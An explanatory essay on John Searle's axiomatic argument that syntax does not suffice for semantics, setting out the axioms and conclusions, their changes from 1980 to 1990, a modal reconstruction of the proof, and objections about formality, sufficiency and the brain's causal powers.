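# Searle's Axiomatic Argument That Syntax Does Not Suffice for Semantics

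## What does Searle's argument from axioms say?

John Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. From 1980 onwards he argued that nothing gets a mind merely by running a computer program, however convincing the results. The argument is best known through the story of the Chinese room, in which a man who reads no Chinese gives good Chinese answers by following a rule book. Searle also put it as a short derivation from three axioms, which are that programs are formal, that minds have contents, and that form is not enough for content. He concluded that no program is by itself enough for a mind. He then added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and drew three more conclusions about brains and artificial minds.

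Searle set out the argument in numbered axioms and conclusions in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, published in *Scientific American* in January 1990. In the same issue, Paul and Patricia Churchland's *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) rejected the third axiom and held that systems modelled on the brain might be conscious, even if conventional AI was unlikely to be. Searle replied to their article in his own.

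### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle begins by asking whether a machine could think *just by virtue of* implementing a computer program, which means actually running it in some physical system. He sets aside the broader question of whether machines can think at all. If a machine is any physical system that can perform certain functions, then the answer is yes, because human beings are machines and they think.

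Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that anything running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, thereby has a mind in the same sense as a person does, because running such a program is all there is to having a mind. He gives its usual slogan as "The mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware." On this view the material makes no difference, so a computer made of old beer cans and wires and powered by windmills would have thoughts if it ran the right program. Weak AI, which Searle did not object to, is the more cautious view that computer models help people study the mind, as they help people study the weather or the economy. Someone can accept weak AI without believing that a model of a mind thinks, just as nobody believes that a model of a storm is wet.

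Searle believed that leading AI researchers held the view he was attacking. *Can Computers Think?* (1984), a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science*, reports the views of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, two founders of AI research. According to Searle, Simon said that existing computers literally think, and Newell said that we have discovered intelligence to be a matter of manipulating physical symbols. Searle's earlier paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), took as its example a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories, including questions whose answers the story left out. For example, if a story says that a man was served a hamburger burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, a program of this kind answers that he did not eat it. Searle said in a note that he did not ascribe strong AI to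 Schank himself. In the 1980 paper, strong AI also had a second part, the claim that the program explains how human beings understand stories. The 1990 definition leaves this out, and Axioms 1 to 3 bear only on the first part.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets full of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. For example, he might have to take a "squiggle-squiggle" from basket one and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" from basket two. People outside hand in small bunches of symbols, and he follows the book and hands other bunches back. He does not know that the bunches coming in are questions and the ones he returns are answers, but the rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. When someone asks for his favourite colour, he replies that it is blue,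 though he also likes green a lot, without knowing that the question is about colours. The rule book is the program, and Searle is the computer. He passes the Turing test for Chinese, proposed by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. In Searle's description of the test, if an expert cannot tell a computer's performance from that of a person with some ability, the computer has the ability too. Yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concludes that if he does not understand Chinese solely by running the program, neither does any other digital computer, since no computer has, just by running the program, anything that he lacks.

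### The terms

In this argument, a *program* is a set of exact rules for changing symbols, and one can state the rules without mentioning what the symbols mean or what machine will follow them. Searle's example comes from Turing's early theory of computers: print a 0 on the tape, move one square to the left, erase a 1.

*Syntax* covers the shapes and arrangement of symbols, and the rules that depend only on these. The squiggle rule is syntactic because a person can follow it just by looking at the symbols. Searle uses "formal" and "syntactic" interchangeably, and in 1980 he explained that "formal" means only that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. This sense of syntax is broader than the grammar of a language, and includes, for example, a rule that replaces every 0 with a 1.

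*Semantics*, or content, is what a symbol or a mental state means. If a person types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it correctly answers "4". But according to Searle, the computer has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. He claims that the symbols have no interpretation for the machine, rather than that it lacks some further knowledge about them.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate, but a vague anxiety with no object lacks intentionality. Intentions are only one kind of mental state that has it. Searle uses "semantics" and "intentionality" interchangeably in the derivation because he thinks mental states are about things by virtue of their content.

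The third axiom also contains two phrases from logic. One thing is *constitutive of* another when being the second consists in being the first, as being water consists in being H₂O. One thing is *sufficient for* another when nothing can have the first without the second. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides, although having four sides does not consist in being square. "Can" is ambiguous here, since beheading is sufficient for death by the laws of nature, whereas a square has four sides as a matter of logic. Searle means the logical sense, since in 1984 he called the principle a conceptual truth. Read this way, the axiom leaves open whether some law of nature ties a particular kind of running machine to a mind.

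### The axioms and conclusions

These are the steps of 1990, with Searle's own words in quotation marks.

- **Axiom 1.** Any computer program is "formal (syntactic)."
- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have "mental contents (semantics)."
- **Axiom 3.** By itself, syntax is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."
- **Conclusion 1.** A program is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for" a mind.
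- **Axiom 4.** "Brains cause minds."
- **Conclusion 2.** "Any other system capable of causing minds" must have "causal powers (at least) equivalent to those of brains."
- **Conclusion 3.** "Any artifact that produced mental phenomena, any artificial brain," must be able to "duplicate the specific causal powers of brains", and it cannot do so "just by running a formal program."
- **Conclusion 4.** However human brains in fact give rise to mental phenomena, they cannot do it "solely by virtue of running a computer program."

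Searle writes that Conclusion 1 is just another way of saying that strong AI is false. He thinks it follows immediately from the first three axioms, though confirming this takes some logical work.

Searle spends the most effort on Axiom 1, which he explains with two points. First, symbols and programs are abstract. A 0 has no essential physical properties, so anything can serve as a 0 as long as the machine can tell it from a 1. Searle thinks people are tempted to picture a computer as a silicon chip and then wonder whether syntax, like a physical phenomenon such as electromagnetic radiation, might have undiscovered powers. He considers this a mistake about what kind of thing syntax is. Second, the rules operate on symbols without reference to meaning, so the symbols can stand for whatever the programmer or user wants. Searle does not intend either point to belittle computers. Because programs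 are formal, one program can run on many kinds of hardware and one piece of hardware can run any number of programs, and he calls it astonishing how much people can encode in this way.

Searle regards Axiom 2 as a reminder of something obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he knows English and attaches meanings to them. He attaches no meanings to the Chinese symbols he handles in the room. The axiom allows that minds have syntax too, and Searle says that thoughts involving language have both syntax and semantics. The words "by itself" therefore matter in Axiom 3, because he grants that minds may use symbols but denies that the symbols alone could account for what the thoughts are about.

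Searle says that the Chinese room demonstrated Axiom 3, and also that the axiom is "at one level" true by definition, because it marks the difference between elements that have no intrinsic meaning and phenomena that do. These are very different kinds of support, and most of the later dispute is over whether either succeeds. Axiom 4 is shorthand for the biological claim that brain processes cause mental events. Conclusion 1 does not depend on it.

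### Three versions, 1980 to 1990

Before he stated the argument as axioms, Searle numbered five claims in the abstract of his 1980 paper. The first is that intentionality in humans and animals is a product of causal features of the brain, which he called an empirical fact. The second is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. He thought the other three followed from these two: brains do not produce intentionality by running a program, any mechanism that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and nobody will create it artificially just by designing programs. The list does not include the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, but the body of the paper contains the material for it. There Searle said that a computer has "a syntax but no semantics" and contrasted programs, which are purely formal, with beliefs, which are defined by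 their content.

Searle first gave the full derivation in 1984, in the second of that year's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series. Radio 4 broadcast the lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984), on 14 November, and the book chapter has nearly the same text. The lecture lists four premises and four conclusions. The premises are, in order, that "Brains cause minds", that "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics", that programs are "entirely defined by their formal, or syntactical, structure", and that minds have semantic contents. The three lists match up as follows.

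| 1990 | 1984 | 1980 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1, programs are formal | Premise 3 | not numbered |
| Axiom 2, minds have contents | Premise 4 | not numbered |
| Axiom 3, syntax and semantics | Premise 2, without "constitutive of" | not numbered |
| Axiom 4, brains cause minds | Premise 1 | Claim 1, about intentionality |
| Conclusion 1, programs and minds | Conclusion 1 | Claim 2, about intentionality |
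| Conclusion 2, other systems | Conclusion 3 | Claim 4 |
| Conclusion 3, artificial brains | Conclusion 4 | Claim 5 |
| Conclusion 4, human brains | Conclusion 2 | Claim 3 |

The gaps in the right-hand column show what changed. In 1980 the story had to support the claim about programs directly. A man could run the program and still lack the understanding, so running the program is not enough. From 1984 the story supports a general principle, which in turn supports the conclusion. A critic who finds the story unconvincing now has to answer the principle too, which Searle thinks people accept anyway once they understand its terms. In *Can Computers Think?* he describes the story as a way to remind us of something we knew all along.

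In the same chapter, Searle calls the premises a set of axioms on which all, or nearly all, of the disputants agree. But he gives evidence of agreement on only two of the four. He says that even hardcore enthusiasts for AI accept that brain processes cause mental states and that programs are formal, but he doesn't say that they accept the premise about syntax and semantics.

The wording also changed between 1984 and 1990. The earlier phrase "entirely defined" is stronger than "formal", since a formal thing can have other properties too, and the difference matters to whether Conclusion 1 follows. The 1990 axiom drops the stronger idea, though Searle's gloss still calls the symbols "purely formal". The 1990 version adds "constitutive of", which is not in the 1984 premises or conclusions, although the 1984 chapter does ask whether running the right program is "sufficient for, or constitutive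 of, thinking". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the phrase "derivation from axioms" dates from a 1989 paper by Searle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates the three-premise form of the argument to 1984. Searle's 1984 chapter does draw its first conclusion from only three premises, the second, third and fourth. But the encyclopedia's order, and its clause that syntax is "neither constitutive of, nor sufficient for" semantic content, come from his 1990 *Scientific American* article. Both orders were in use that year. *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, is dated five months after the article but copies out Searle's "axioms" in the 1984 order. Critics can therefore mean different claims by "axiom 2". In the 1984 order it is the claim that syntax is not enough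 for semantics, and in the 1990 order it is the claim that minds have contents.

### What Searle says he has not shown

Straight after Conclusion 1 Searle lists four points on which he expects readers to go wrong.

Searle has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. He holds that anything that can be simulated computationally can also be described as a computer. This includes brains, at some levels of description, so brains are computers that think. In 1984 he said that even the pen on his desk is a computer, with the very dull program "Stay there." He thinks none of this supports strong AI, because a system can think and fit a computational description without its thinking consisting in the computation.

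Searle has not tried to show that only biological systems can think, and he regards the matter as "up for grabs". Brains are the only things we know that think, but people might find others in the universe or build them. In the 1984 chapter, he imagines Martians whose heads contain only green slime. If the slime produces a mental life, then the Martians have minds, and the slime has whatever causal powers are needed to produce them.

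Searle's third point is that strong AI is the claim that computers with the right programs *must* be thinking, because there is nothing more to thinking than running such a program. He says the Churchlands misread it as the claim that computers might turn out to think, and misread him as denying this on grounds of common sense. His conclusion is therefore narrower than its reputation. Someone can accept Conclusion 1 and still believe that an actual machine understands Chinese because of its program together with its circuitry or its dealings with the world.

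Searle's target is the program by itself. Real computers give off heat and humming noises, and later in the article Searle says there is no logically compelling reason why they could not give off consciousness too. He thinks the idea is scientifically out of the question, but says the Chinese room was never meant to refute it. The idea would not support strong AI anyway, because the consciousness would come from the machine's physical features, which its defenders consider irrelevant.

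Searle sometimes writes less carefully than this list requires. He ends the article by remarking that when it comes to minds the computer "doesn't even get started", but by his own account that is true only of a computer considered as something that runs a program.

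## Does the first conclusion follow from the first three axioms?

Conclusion 1 follows from Axioms 1 to 3, though not quite as Searle worded them in 1990. "Formal" has to mean purely formal, the axiom about human minds has to cover every possible mind, and "sufficient" has to mean the same thing throughout. With these changes the proof is short and hard to fault, but each change also strengthens an axiom, which makes it easier to doubt.

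### The proof

*Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI* (Melnyk 1996) reconstructs the derivation in detail. Melnyk thought it was Searle's best argument, and suspected that Searle only ever meant the Chinese room as a vivid way of presenting it. Melnyk's example is a machine that thinks about Vienna. If strong AI is true, there is some program such that anything running it must be thinking about Vienna. Philosophers often explain this kind of "must" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Strong AI then implies that, in every possible world, whatever runs this program is thinking about Vienna.

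For the general proof, let R be the property of running some program p, M the property of having a mind, and C the property of having states with content. Let □(R → M) mean that in every possible world, everything that has R also has M.

1. Suppose that strong AI is right about p, so that running p guarantees a mind: □(R → M).
2. By Axiom 2, anything with a mind has content: □(M → C).
3. Put these together. In every possible world, whatever runs p has a mind, and whatever has a mind has content. So running p guarantees content: □(R → C).
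4. By Axiom 1, R is a formal property. Whether a thing has it depends only on the arrangement of the thing's symbols and the rules by which they change.
5. By Axiom 3, no formal property guarantees content. R is a formal property, so □(R → C) is false.
6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false. Nothing here depends on which program p is, so no program guarantees a mind.

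Searle stressed that the conclusion denies only that whatever runs the right program must have a mind. Melnyk thinks the philosopher Georges Rey missed this when he claimed in a footnote that Searle's argument is invalid. The argument would be invalid if it concluded that no computer has a mind, since a computer might get one in some way other than by running a program.

Step 4 moves from programs to running them, and critics dispute whether running a program is as formal as the program itself.

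The second half of Conclusion 1, that programs are not *constitutive* of minds, needs no separate proof. If having a mind consisted in running a program p, then nothing could run p without having a mind, just as nothing can be H₂O without being water. So a program that is not sufficient for a mind cannot be constitutive of one either.

The argument would fail, however, if the third axiom were only that syntax does not constitute semantics. Being a square consists in being an equilateral rectangle, and all squares have four sides, but having four sides does not consist in being an equilateral rectangle, since many other shapes have four sides. Similarly, having a mind could consist in running a program, and all minds could have content, even if content did not consist in syntax. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

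### What "formal" has to mean

Axiom 1 as printed allows programs to be more than their form, and on that reading the argument fails. The following argument has the same structure: cats have weight, animals have metabolisms, and weight by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for metabolism, so being a cat is not sufficient for being an animal. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, because cats have properties other than weight. To rule out the same problem for programs, Axiom 1 has to mean that there is nothing more to a program than its form.

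In *Kan Searle tänka?* (Swedish for "Can Searle think?"), Jan Eric Larsson (1992) makes the same demand and considers a milder axiom, that programs are merely *describable* in formal terms. Axiom 3 would then have to mean that nothing formally describable can produce mental states. Larsson calls this absurd, because it would rule out a scientific description of even the human brain. He doubts that Searle meant it, and Searle's remark that brains are computers at some levels of description supports that doubt.

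Melnyk accepts that Axiom 1 needs the strict reading, but disputes the axiom on that reading. On the account he thinks Searle assumes, a machine runs a program if its physical states pair off one to one with the states the program mentions, and it moves from state to state as the program requires and would have done so if the inputs had been different. Nothing else about the physical states matters, so on this account running a program is purely formal and step 4 is correct.

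Melnyk's alternative keeps all of this but also requires some of the machine's states, such as its input states, to have particular causal links to things outside the machine. In his deliberately crude example, the state for one input might have to depend on red objects and the state for another on round ones. Running a program would then also involve relations between symbols and the world. Those relations might guarantee content even if no relations among symbols do, so strong AI could be true of programs in this richer sense.

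Without claiming that the alternative is correct, Melnyk argues that Searle needs his own account to fit every kind of program and gives no good reason to think it does. Searle accepts that, on the standard definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules matches the program. Melnyk thinks this is simply false and counts it against the definition. He also argues that Turing, the likely authority for Searle's account, never required it. Turing's 1936 paper includes an instruction to print a 1, which Melnyk takes to mean printing something that can stand for the number.

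This objection limits the argument but does not refute it. Melnyk says that no program in Searle's sense guarantees a mind, and that supporters of strong AI who share Searle's account are mistaken. His richer notion of a program also departs from the view Searle described, on which only the program matters. Two machines could follow identical rules, and only the one with the right links to the world would be running such a program. Melnyk replies, correctly, that machines made of many different materials could still have those links, but a computer sealed in a box could not.

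### Which minds, and whose semantics

Axiom 2 is about human minds, but strong AI is about machines. If only human minds had to have content, a machine might have a mind without any. Similarly, human hearts have four chambers and no two-chambered pump does, yet some two-chambered pumps are hearts, such as those of fish. The proof therefore needs the premise that every possible mind has content. Searle's 1984 premise was about minds in general, but his 1990 axiom is only about human minds, which makes it too weak for the proof.

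Melnyk avoids the problem by arguing about one kind of mental state at a time. Thinking about Vienna is by definition about Vienna, so no further axiom about minds is necessary. But this narrower conclusion covers only states such as beliefs, desires and thoughts, not moods that are about nothing in particular, so the proof would not apply to a machine whose whole mental life consisted of vague anxiety. This is a small loss for Searle, since defenders of strong AI hoped for machines that understand stories.

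"Semantics" also has to mean the same thing in Axioms 2 and 3. Larsson points out that in Axiom 2 it means roughly mental content, whereas in Axiom 3 it could have its usual meaning in the study of language. On the linguistic reading, Axiom 3 is the modest claim that rules for arranging words do not determine what the words mean, and nothing about minds follows from it. On the mental reading, it is the claim that symbol manipulation cannot produce a mind, which Larsson thinks assumes what Searle set out to prove. He accuses Searle of using the ambiguity to make a disputed claim about minds seem as certain as an uncontroversial one about language.

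The proof is also stricter than it has to be about which thing has the mind. In Step 1, whatever runs p has a mind. In a note, Melnyk prefers a looser version, in which running p guarantees that *something* has a mind, though perhaps not the thing running it. The proof still works if we also change Axiom 3 to mean that no formal property of one thing guarantees content in anything at all. But that version of Axiom 3 is much harder to support with a story about one man who fails to understand.

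*Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (McCarthy, 1989) asks readers to imagine that the man in the Chinese room has memorised all the rules. McCarthy calls the man's usual personality Man1, and the personality of the process that Man1 carries out Man2. "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't," he writes. If this description makes sense, Man1's ignorance of Chinese does not refute the looser version of strong AI.

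### No syntax, or not just any syntax

"Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" can mean that having *some* syntax is not enough, or that *no* syntax is enough, however elaborate. Similarly, having a shape is not sufficient for having four sides, since triangles have shapes too, but being square is sufficient. Step 5 needs the second, stronger claim, because defenders of strong AI never thought that just any program would be enough.

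Melnyk states Axiom 3 in the strong form but gives only simple examples for it. Someone could learn all the grammar of Russian without learning what a single word means, and might not even be able to tell that it was a real language. In elementary logic, a student can let the letter F stand for "is a fish" on Monday and "is French" on Tuesday while all the rules stay the same. These examples support Melnyk's conclusion that syntactic facts do not *in general* fix semantic ones. But strong AI is about programs that could hold a conversation, and the examples leave open whether such a program is different. Searle answers that more symbol manipulation is only more of the same. He may be right, but he needs a reason that covers every program, not just a list of programs that fail.

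### How strong a guarantee?

So far, "sufficient" has meant sufficient in every possible world. But it could also mean sufficient because of what words mean or because of the laws of nature, and Axiom 3 and Conclusion 1 mean something different on each reading.

| What kind of guarantee? | Axiom 3 is then the claim that | Conclusion 1 then rules out that |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | no formal description implies content just by what the words mean | "it runs p" implies "it has a mind" by definition |
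| By what things are | for any form, some possible thing has it without content | having a mind consists in running p |
| By the laws of nature | for any form, a thing could have it without content even under our laws | running p always produces a mind in our universe |

Someone who denies the third kind of guarantee must also deny the other two, since whatever is true by definition or by nature is also true under our laws. Each claim in the table is therefore harder to establish than the one above it.

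The proof is valid on every row as long as the argument stays on that row, as Melnyk explicitly says. He chooses the second reading because the other two make strong AI either incredible or too weak. On the first, strong AI would be incredible because "it runs the right program" surely doesn't *mean* "it has a mind". On the third, it would be too weak because it would be compatible with property dualism, the view that mental properties are something extra that the physical facts do not fully determine. Defending Axiom 3 on one row and drawing the conclusion on a lower one would be invalid. For example, it is not a truth of logic that a beheaded man dies, but it doesn't follow that some beheaded men might recover.

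Searle risks this slide when he calls Axiom 3 true by definition "at one level". A definition can support the first row, but strong AI belongs on the second, since Searle describes it as the view that running the right program is all there is to thinking. Nobody could find out that water is H₂O by reflecting on the two words, yet being water consists in being H₂O. A defender of strong AI can say the same about thought and computation, and a point about definitions would not refute the claim. Searle needs either to show that the concepts of form and content reveal that form can exist without content, or to give an example in which it does.

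In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle already used "sufficient" in two ways, for what brain processes do and for what programs fail to do. For brains he means the third kind of guarantee, a matter of empirical cause and effect. If the word has the same sense both times, he is claiming that no program produces intentionality even by a law of nature. That is a scientific claim, which no definition or conceptual truth could establish.

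Axiom 3, on its first two readings, therefore poses little threat to a computationalist who believes that in our universe the right program always brings a mind with it, just as heating a metal rod makes it longer. She can agree that there are possible worlds with other laws in which the same program runs and nobody thinks. Melnyk thinks he can block this reply. He observes in a note that it is *physically* possible for the meanings of the letters in elementary logic to vary while the syntax stays the same, so syntax is not sufficient even by the laws of nature. But his example shows only that the syntax of elementary logic is not sufficient. It is compatible with a law that links content to some much richer program.

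Herbert Simon, whom Searle had named as a believer in thinking computers, made a related distinction with Stuart Eisenstadt in 2002. "Logical" strong AI is the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands, and they conceded that Searle had refuted it. They defended "empirical" strong AI, the thesis that people can program a computer to convincingly meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. This is weaker than the law of nature in the table, since one successful computer would prove it. Searle could accept it as well, if meeting the ordinary criteria does not amount to understanding. So they give up very little by conceding the logical thesis, and the remaining disagreement is about what counts as understanding.

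Hauser's *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997) puts the complaint more harshly. Hauser takes AI proper to be the claim that computers can think or already do, and he says an argument against strong AI in Searle's sense, the theory that thought is the same thing as computation, misses that claim altogether. He thinks the argument seems powerful because Searle uses "strong AI" for both. If the target is only the theory, he finds the argument more interesting but still unsound. His first charge is fair to many of the argument's readers but less fair to the 1990 article, given Searle's disclaimers there.

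McCarthy complains that Axiom 3 is vague because Searle explains neither "semantics" nor "sufficient for". He looks for Searle's meaning in an example from later in the article. The man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while an onlooker takes them for stock-market predictions, and Searle says that the possible interpretations are unlimited. McCarthy treats this as a testable claim about texts and argues that experience with codes shows it is false. An English message encoded by swapping each letter for another generally has only one solution if it is longer than about 20 letters. Chinese would need a longer text, but surely no more than a few hundred characters. If the character for "dog" means IBM in one sentence, it has to mean IBM in the next, so the stock-market reading soon stops making sense.

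This is a good argument if "sufficient" means enough for an intelligent reader to work out the meaning. It does not refute Axiom 3 on the readings in the table, because an absurdly complicated interpretation is still a possible one. McCarthy allows that there could be a language in which the Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction, although its rules would almost certainly be as long as the conversation. He could reply that Searle is not entitled to call such a thing an interpretation, and that nobody has any better evidence that Searle knows English. By June 1990 his complaint covered all the axioms, which he wrote in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* "don't have a unique interpretation".

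### From the story to the axiom

Some critics have said that Searle's argument contains a plain logical mistake, but most of them mean the Chinese room argument for Axiom 3, not the proof above.

Jack Copeland found one such mistake in the step from the man to the room. *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (Damper, 2004) reports his "logical reply", which is that even if the man's symbol manipulation does not enable *him* to understand Chinese, it does not follow that it does not enable the *room* to. Copeland does not claim that the room understands. He compares the inference to arguing that if the man has no taxable assets in Japan, neither does the organisation he belongs to. Damper objects that company law creates organisations specifically so that they can hold assets, and that nothing like this is true of the room. But Copeland needs only one clear case where an inference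 from part to whole fails, and the tax example provides one.

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) tries to show that Searle's mistake is about possibility. He writes out the Chinese Room story as six premises, such as that the man knows no Chinese and that his answers match a fluent speaker's. The seventh premise is that if all six can be true together, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer splits this premise into two claims. He grants that the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, but disputes that syntax is insufficient if the man lacks them. He imagines a world much like ours but with one extra law, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world the man might understand nothing because his system is too simple, while a richer one would give him understanding. Shaffer sees nothing contradictory in such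 a law, since liquidity also emerges from things that are not liquid, and he adds that the imagined world may be our own.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, meaning how far its "must" or "can" extends. Shaffer's argument certainly has a problem of this sort. He says that syntax could be sufficient because there are possible worlds where it is. But in the strict sense, sufficiency is a claim about every possible world. A world with a special law linking syntax to meaning shows only that the link could hold as a law of nature. If there is another possible world without that law, where the same program runs and nothing understands, then syntax is not strictly sufficient. Shaffer's world therefore does not refute Axiom 3 on its second reading. It does illustrate what a computationalist who relies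 on laws of nature believes about our world, and nothing in the Chinese room shows that our world lacks such a law.

Damper went on to fit the story into a general pattern for thought experiments devised by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, explain the pattern, which here consists of five claims that are supposed to be inconsistent:

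- Strong AI is true.
- If strong AI is true, then a certain claim about running the Chinese program is necessarily true.
- If that claim were true and Searle ran the program by hand, he would understand Chinese.
- It is impossible for Searle to understand Chinese in this way.
- It is possible for Searle to run the program by hand and answer like a native speaker.

Searle gives up the first claim, and his critics differ over which of the others they reject. For example, someone who thinks no human being could run such a program rejects the fifth.

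But Mulder and Muller prove that all five claims can be true together. The third is about what *would* happen if some condition held. They adopt David Lewis's theory, on which we judge such statements by looking at situations similar enough to the actual one. If the condition holds only in situations too remote to count, the statement is true by default, and nothing follows about what Searle would understand. To get a contradiction, they have to add a sixth claim, that if the condition is possible and the "would" statement is true, then its outcome is possible too. A critic could reject this claim if they think a man running a conversation program by hand is too far from reality for us to learn anything from it. The proof from the axioms has no such gap, because steps 1 to 3 are about every possible world, including the remote ones.

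## What does the axiom that brains cause minds add?

Axiom 4 adds almost nothing to the case against strong AI. The proof of Conclusion 1 does not mention brains, and a defender of strong AI can accept that brains cause minds. Searle uses the axiom to draw Conclusions 2, 3 and 4, which are about brains and artificial minds. Conclusion 2 is either empty or unsupported, depending on what "causal powers" means, and the other two rely mainly on Conclusion 1.

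### The evidence from thirst

Searle's main example in 1990 of a brain process causing a mental state is thirst. A peptide (a short chain of amino acids) called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and this firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. Searle calls this "bottom up" causation because events in single cells produce a higher-level mental state. He says that, as far as anyone knows, every mental event has causes of this sort, from feeling thirsty to thinking about a mathematical theorem.

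The axiom that brains cause minds is half of the view that Searle later called biological naturalism. In his 1984 lecture, he said that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes, and that these processes are also realised in the structure of those elements. Similarly, the behaviour of water's molecules makes it liquid, but the liquidity is a feature of the water and not a further substance. The derivation needs only the causal half, which even a property dualist, who thinks that mental properties are additional to physical ones, can accept.

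Few people in the debate deny Axiom 4, but Searle draws more from the thirst example than the axiom states. He is struck by how specific the brain's anatomy and chemistry are, and he says that its specific biochemical properties enable it to cause consciousness. The example shows that a particular chemical brings on a particular feeling in human bodies, but not that nothing else could. In Searle's own account, angiotensin II matters because it makes certain neurons fire, so as far as that account goes, anything else that made them fire would also cause thirst. One can then ask whether something other than those neurons could cause thirst too.

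### Equivalent to brains in what way?

From Axiom 4 Searle "immediately" derives Conclusion 2, that any other system capable of causing minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Similarly, he says, an electric engine that runs a car as fast as a petrol engine does must have at least an equivalent power output. In the 1984 version, which Hauser quotes, a diesel engine matches a petrol engine at 75 miles an hour. Searle adds that nothing about mechanisms follows from the conclusion.

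If "equivalent causal powers" means the power to cause minds, Conclusion 2 follows, because brains have this power and so does anything else that causes minds. But the conclusion then rules out no machine, since it amounts to the claim that whatever can cause minds can cause minds. It also needs a small qualification, because a system that caused only a very simple mind would not have to match a human brain. The engine comparison is about running a car *as fast as* a petrol engine does, and a moped engine can move a person with much less power.

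If "equivalent causal powers" means the particular powers by which brains cause minds, such as their biochemistry, then Conclusion 2 is a substantial claim, but it doesn't follow. Brains may be enough to cause minds without their particular powers being required. Hauser compares the inference to arguing that since atomic bombs cause death, anything that causes death must be as powerful as an atomic bomb, so dynamite can't kill anyone.

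Hauser thinks this ambiguity explains why many readers believe that Searle has shown that computers cannot think. They are tempted to reason as follows:

1. Anything that causes minds must have causal powers equivalent to the brain's.
2. No existing computer has causal powers equivalent to the brain's.
3. So no existing computer causes a mind.

The first premise is certain only if the powers are just the power to cause minds, but the second is obvious only if they include everything else that brains do. If both premises are about the power to cause minds, the second is the claim the two sides dispute. Hauser leaves open whether Searle relied on this argument, and Searle does not set it out in his 1990 article.

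Hauser also tests a reading between these two, on which a system must match the brain only in the respects that matter for causing minds. The engine comparison suggests that there might be a mental equivalent of horsepower. Engineers can calculate a petrol engine's horsepower from its compression ratio and its displacement, the volume its pistons sweep. Perhaps scientists will one day estimate a brain's mental capacities from its chemistry in the same way. But an electric motor produces horsepower without any displacement or compression ratio. So even if chemistry turned out to be crucial in brains and electrical switching irrelevant, computers might still produce minds by switching. Searle's own comparison supports Hauser here, since the two engines deliver the same power by completely different means.

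### The 1980 version

The claim about causal powers is older than the axioms. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle says that certain brain processes are *sufficient* for intentionality, and that any mechanism producing intentionality *must* have causal powers equal to the brain's. He calls the second claim a "trivial consequence" of the first. MacQueen (1990) disputed that phrase in the title of *Not a trivial consequence*, and Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain*, subtitled "The necessity of sufficiency".

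The 1980 paper contains both ways of understanding the claim. Searle allows that other physical and chemical processes might produce exactly the same effects as ours, and he calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Here, having the brain's powers can only mean being able to produce the same effects. But later in the paper he rules out computers built from water pipes or toilet paper, calling these materials "the wrong kind of stuff" on the ground that intentionality requires the brain's causal powers. The trivial claim can't show that they are the wrong kind, because to know that water pipes lack the power to cause minds, we would first have to know that they can't cause minds.

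Searle also says that intentionality is as likely to depend on the biochemistry of its origins as lactation or photosynthesis is. This is a reasonable guess about human beings. But milk is a substance, largely defined by its chemical composition. Nobody has shown that the belief that it is raining must have a particular chemical composition, and defenders of strong AI deny that it must.

In 1990 Searle is more careful. He says that a system made of "silicon, beer cans or whatever" would need the relevant capacities, but he does not claim that Conclusion 2 shows that it lacks them.

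### Which of the brain's powers matter?

Churchland and Churchland end their article by discussing Conclusion 2. They assume that Searle does not want an artificial mind to have *all* the powers of a brain, which include smelling bad when rotting, harbouring slow viruses such as kuru, and turning yellow when stained with horseradish peroxidase. Requiring all of these would be like requiring an artificial flying device to lay eggs. They take him to mean only the powers relevant to conscious intelligence, which people can identify only by investigation. The Churchlands think he hints that a candidate for artificial intelligence must reproduce every level of the brain, including the biochemical one, and they call this "almost surely too strong".

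The Churchlands' evidence comes from Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, which built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. In animals, both organs do complex processing before they pass signals on. Mead's group based the circuits on the anatomy and physiology of the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea, and built them as analog chips, in which electrical quantities vary continuously instead of standing for 0s and 1s. The chips respond in real time to actual light and sound, and the Churchlands report that their output is dramatically similar to that of the organs. The chips contain no neurochemicals, so neurochemicals are not necessary for these results.

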